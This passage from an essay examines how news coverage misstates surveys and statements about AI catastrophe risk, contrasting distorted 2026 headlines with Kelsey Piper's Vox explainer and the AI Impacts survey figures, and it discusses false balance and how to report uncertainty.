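The third figure is the 36% of computational linguists who agreed in 2022 that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Stanford University's AI Index, a widely read annual report, repeated the result in April 2023, and news outlets quickly picked it up. Improve the News' *Survey* is headlined "36% of Researchers Fear 'Nuclear Level' AI Catastrophe". Below the headline, a summary of one side of the debate says a third of researchers are "warning" of a major catastrophe.

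Journalists had described computational linguists as researchers in general, and had described people who found something plausible as fearing it, then as warning about it. Someone can find it plausible that their house will burn down this century without fearing it or warning the neighbours. The survey question also covers more than machines that escape control. A respondent might have been thinking of a faulty military system that starts a war by mistake.

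### Coverage in September 2026

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, news outlets had to report within hours on a subject experts had disagreed about for decades. Two days later, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) listed nine "AI Experts Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon". One, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he didn't know what his probabilities were "on literal extinction", though he saw many ways for AI to go badly. Another, Anna Wang of Anthropic, had written that there was no viable scientific plan for dealing with the risks of self-improving AI. Zeteo quotes no date from either of them. Both were plainly alarmed, but the belief described in the headline was more specific than what they had expressed.

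Such lists date back to at least 2015, when the writer Ramez Naam collected sceptical researchers in a Marginal Revolution post responding to warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. Scott Alexander answered with a list of worried researchers in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, but he also explained why he didn't think there was the kind of controversy that "dueling lists of luminaries" suggest. Together the lists showed that some researchers were worried and others weren't, but someone who read only one couldn't have known how much of the field it left out.

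Headlines also named a different danger from the one an expert described. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". People could survive an irreversible loss of control, but someone who reads only the headline will not learn that this was the risk Christiano described.

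CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported an estimate that Evan Hubinger had given for the next decade, but the headline left out the period. Hubinger had also said that the risk from present models was low, which Common Dreams included in its report. The phrase "chance AI could" is also ambiguous, because 10% might be the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone or the chance that it will do so. Hubinger's own post had the same ambiguity, so the editors were not solely responsible for it, but a reporter could have asked him which he meant.

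Coxon said that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worries about what happens when people repeat such a warning as a deadline. He writes that predicting dangerous abilities by 2030 is different from predicting that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will eliminate humanity by then, and that each of these predictions needs its own argument.

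A reporter can also separate what a source has seen from what the source expects. Coxon could say what his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic talked about. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts him as a witness to that but not as an authority on the end of humanity, and complains that the media seldom make this distinction. Making it would have allowed journalists to report with confidence the most newsworthy part of Coxon's posts, which was that many people at the leading AI companies were afraid of what they were building, whether or not they were right to be.

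Other critics thought the whole story was a mistake. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. Bode says the technology industry talked reporters into it. But the Coxon and Hubinger posts that Zeteo reproduces don't mention awareness. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

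In the 2019 interview with Piper, Rob Wiblin had said that this kind of argument lets sceptics dismiss anyone's worry about AI, by calling experts biased and the general public uninformed. A company's employees do have interests, but those interests conflict. Fear of AI may make their products look powerful, but it may also bring regulation, and several of the people on Zeteo's list were criticising their own employers.

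Readers can weigh a source's interests better if a reporter describes them. Reuters' *AI researchers say companies rush self-improving systems, ignoring potentially disastrous risks* (2026) named the safety organisation that had collected laboratory researchers' video testimonies and described its aim of reaching the public directly. But a careful reporter doesn't control the pictures, captions or headlines that many people will look at first. The Jerusalem Post printed the report beneath a stock photograph whose caption dismissed the idea of a robot apocalypse and called biased data the real danger, which was almost the reverse of what the researchers had said.

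### The making of Piper's explainer

Before Piper joined Vox, the site tried a quick way of reporting expert opinion. Illing (2018) asked 17 experts from several fields the question in the article's title, *How worried should we be about artificial intelligence?* Andy Nealen, a computer scientist, said he was "much more excited and vigilant than anxious and concerned". The question invites answers like this because it doesn't specify a danger or a date. Nealen might have been thinking of lost jobs, superintelligence or neither.

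Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* appeared ten months later, in December 2018, and took far longer to produce. She told Wiblin and Harris that on most days she suggested about three stories to her editor, called people about one of them and tried to file it before going home. For this article she had several weeks to write and several more to revise. It ran to more than 5,000 words, and she could have had 8,000 but didn't think the extra length would help readers understand more.

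Her editor began by listing about ten questions that a smart person might ask on hearing that some people worry about AI. Could AI really get that smart? What would it even do? Couldn't people turn it off? The finished article answered nine. This method is better than asking experts how worried they are, because each question isolates a step in the argument. A reader who is convinced that AI could become very capable, but not that it would be hard to turn off, can see exactly where they disagree with Russell.

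Piper also wanted to correct the impression that fear of AI was confined to Silicon Valley. She said that many of the people working on the problem were in universities, and that in polls people in Silicon Valley were less worried than the general public. She tried to make AI sound "as un-sexy as possible", partly because exciting stories about its power might encourage a race to build it.

The article was very good at explaining why some experts were worried, but less good as a picture of the field. Piper argued for one side, as the title indicated. Near the end, she described the people who disagreed as thinking that the worry was premature and the risks overblown. This combines the too-early view with a milder form of the dismissive view, although two months later she told Wiblin that the two were very different. Figures that separate them were already available from AI Impacts' 2016 survey,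 in which only 11% of respondents said that Russell's problem wasn't real, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

This is partly because Piper hoped readers would come away with a general sense that some people should work on AI risk, so that a young researcher who chose the subject wouldn't seem to have joined a cult. She wasn't sure readers would gain much from finer distinctions, such as how OpenAI's approach differed from MIRI's, and was still looking for a way to make such stories interesting. She also doubted that a single 2,000-word article could change anybody's understanding of a complicated idea.

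In *Future Perfect*, a talk about the first year of the Vox section of that name, Piper told an audience of effective altruists, "I'm an effective altruist", and said the same of her colleagues Dylan Matthews and Ezra Klein. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the section but gave it little editorial direction and set no targets for page views. Piper said that if GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists, turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts, Vox would cover it in detail.

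That is a promise of independence from organisations, and there is no reason to doubt it. Independence from a movement's ideas is harder, because a writer's beliefs affect which subjects seem important and which experts she already knows to call. The editor's questions partly helped, because she had to answer an outsider's doubts, but she couldn't learn from them which sceptics she had failed to interview.

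Piper worried about a different kind of inaccuracy, that journalists might persuade people of a simple account of AI risk when a more complicated one is true. The public might then support measures that don't work. In the simple account, technology companies will probably do something stupid, so governments should regulate them before they do. In the more complicated one, anyone who builds advanced AI, including a government or a charity, will run into technical problems that could end badly even under rules that seem cautious. Much of the coverage in September 2026 was about reckless companies, which fits the simple account better.

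### Balance, numbers and distraction

Reporters often deal with disagreement by quoting both sides. For a 2004 study, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers had published from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and to the view that natural fluctuations could explain all of it. Climate scientists were far from equally divided, so these articles gave readers a false picture of what scientists thought.

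Quoting one expert from each side can mislead readers about how far experts agree, even when they are also given the numbers. Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, found this in experiments published in 2016, using questions that panels of experts had already answered. All his participants saw how many experts were on each side. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at distinguishing issues on which experts largely agreed from those on which they were split. Similarly, a journalist who reports a survey of thousands of researchers and then quotes one believer and one sceptic may undo much of the benefit of reporting the survey.

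The comparison with climate change fails because AI experts have no consensus for reporters to hide. Field cites estimates of the chance of catastrophe from effectively zero to 99%. If a reporter quotes one person from each end, both speak for hardly anyone, whereas in climate coverage only one does. The reporter also leaves out the typical researcher, whose estimate is about 5%. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes a related complaint, that the public hears mainly about a future in which AI saves everyone and one in which it kills everyone.

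A consensus among AI researchers would also be weaker evidence than the consensus among climate scientists. Climate scientists can test their models against more than a century of temperature records, but AI researchers have no record of how superintelligent machines behave. Even if 97% of them agreed about the risk of extinction, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

False balance is still possible on narrower questions. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 5% of respondents said that Russell's problem wasn't real, and 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. Giving equal space to the opinion that there is no problem to study would therefore create false balance. But respondents were almost evenly split on whether AI should go faster or slower, so an article could fairly give those two sides equal space. Reporters therefore have to check the balance of opinion on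 each question separately.

Many journalists also fear that readers will stop trusting a figure if they are told it is uncertain. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020, in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them in an article on the BBC News website. When a number came with a range, readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, if at all. Trust fell more when the researchers used words alone to say that the true figure might be higher or lower, which is a good reason to print a range instead of a vague warning.

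But the experiments were about facts such as the unemployment rate, where the doubt comes from measurement. Readers may find disagreement among experts harder to accept. In a review of earlier research, also from 2020, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that stories about scientists disagreeing tended to reduce trust, while stories about the limits of a measurement usually didn't. An honest report on AI risk has to include disagreement, so readers may trust it somewhat less.

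Wording can also blur the difference between disagreement and doubt. *Expert survey on AI risk* (2024), an article about the 2023 AI Impacts results, concludes that machine-learning researchers are "radically unsure" whether powerful AI will be amazing or catastrophic. That's much better than counting them as believers or sceptics, but a group can be deeply divided even if every member is sure, for instance if half are certain of paradise and half of disaster. Many of the survey's respondents did see a real chance of both, so the phrase is partly right, but it makes them sound evenly balanced, when 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

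Ball and Marcus both argue that talk of the apocalypse makes AI's present harms worse or harder to deal with. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, described earlier, suggest that such talk doesn't distract readers from those harms, which still concerned them more after they had seen headlines about catastrophe. But the experiments didn't test whether stories about catastrophe crowd out coverage of present harms. A front page has a fixed amount of room, and in a week like the one after Coxon's resignation, a story about extinction can easily push out one about biased software, even if readers would have cared about both.

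### Four true headlines and one paragraph

A journalist could write each of these headlines from the 2023 AI Impacts results without getting a number wrong.

| Headline | Impression it leaves | What a reader won't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Most AI researchers in survey see at least a 5% chance that machines better than us at everything would be extremely bad | Experts are frightened | 68% think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones |
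| Two in three AI researchers in survey think advanced AI is likelier to turn out well than badly | Experts are calm | Nearly half of those researchers also see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome |
| Even chance of automating every job is 93 years off, AI researchers' forecasts imply | There is plenty of time | A very similar question produced a date of 2047 instead of 2116 |
| More AI researchers in survey favour faster progress than slower | Experts oppose caution | The figures were 38% and 35%, and 70% wanted a higher priority for safety research |

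Many of the same people fit both of the first two headlines, even though the headlines seem to describe opposing camps. If 48% of the optimistic 68% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) fit both. The last headline is true of the 675 people who answered the question, but a gap of three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

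A paragraph has room to keep the date, the danger and the action apart:

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those it invited. Different people answered different questions. Their combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when a similar question asked about automating every job, the date for an even chance was 2116. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years, and 41% of those who answered put it at 10% or more. Most respondents (70%) wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Asked about the pace of AI progress, 35% preferred it slower, 27% at its current speed and 38% faster.

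The paragraph is about 140 words long and leaves out a good deal, including respondents' widespread concern about deepfakes and how the wording of questions affected the extinction estimates. But it shows who answered, what they were estimating and when, and gives readers no reason to take 2116 as a sign that the risk is low or 5% as a call for a pause.

A reporter with room for only one sentence has to choose whether to cover timing, danger or what to do. This sentence is accurate about danger: "In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher who answered gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar loss of power within 100 years." It doesn't cover when AGI will arrive or what anyone should do, so an editor would need another source to add "soon" or "experts urge a halt" to the headline.
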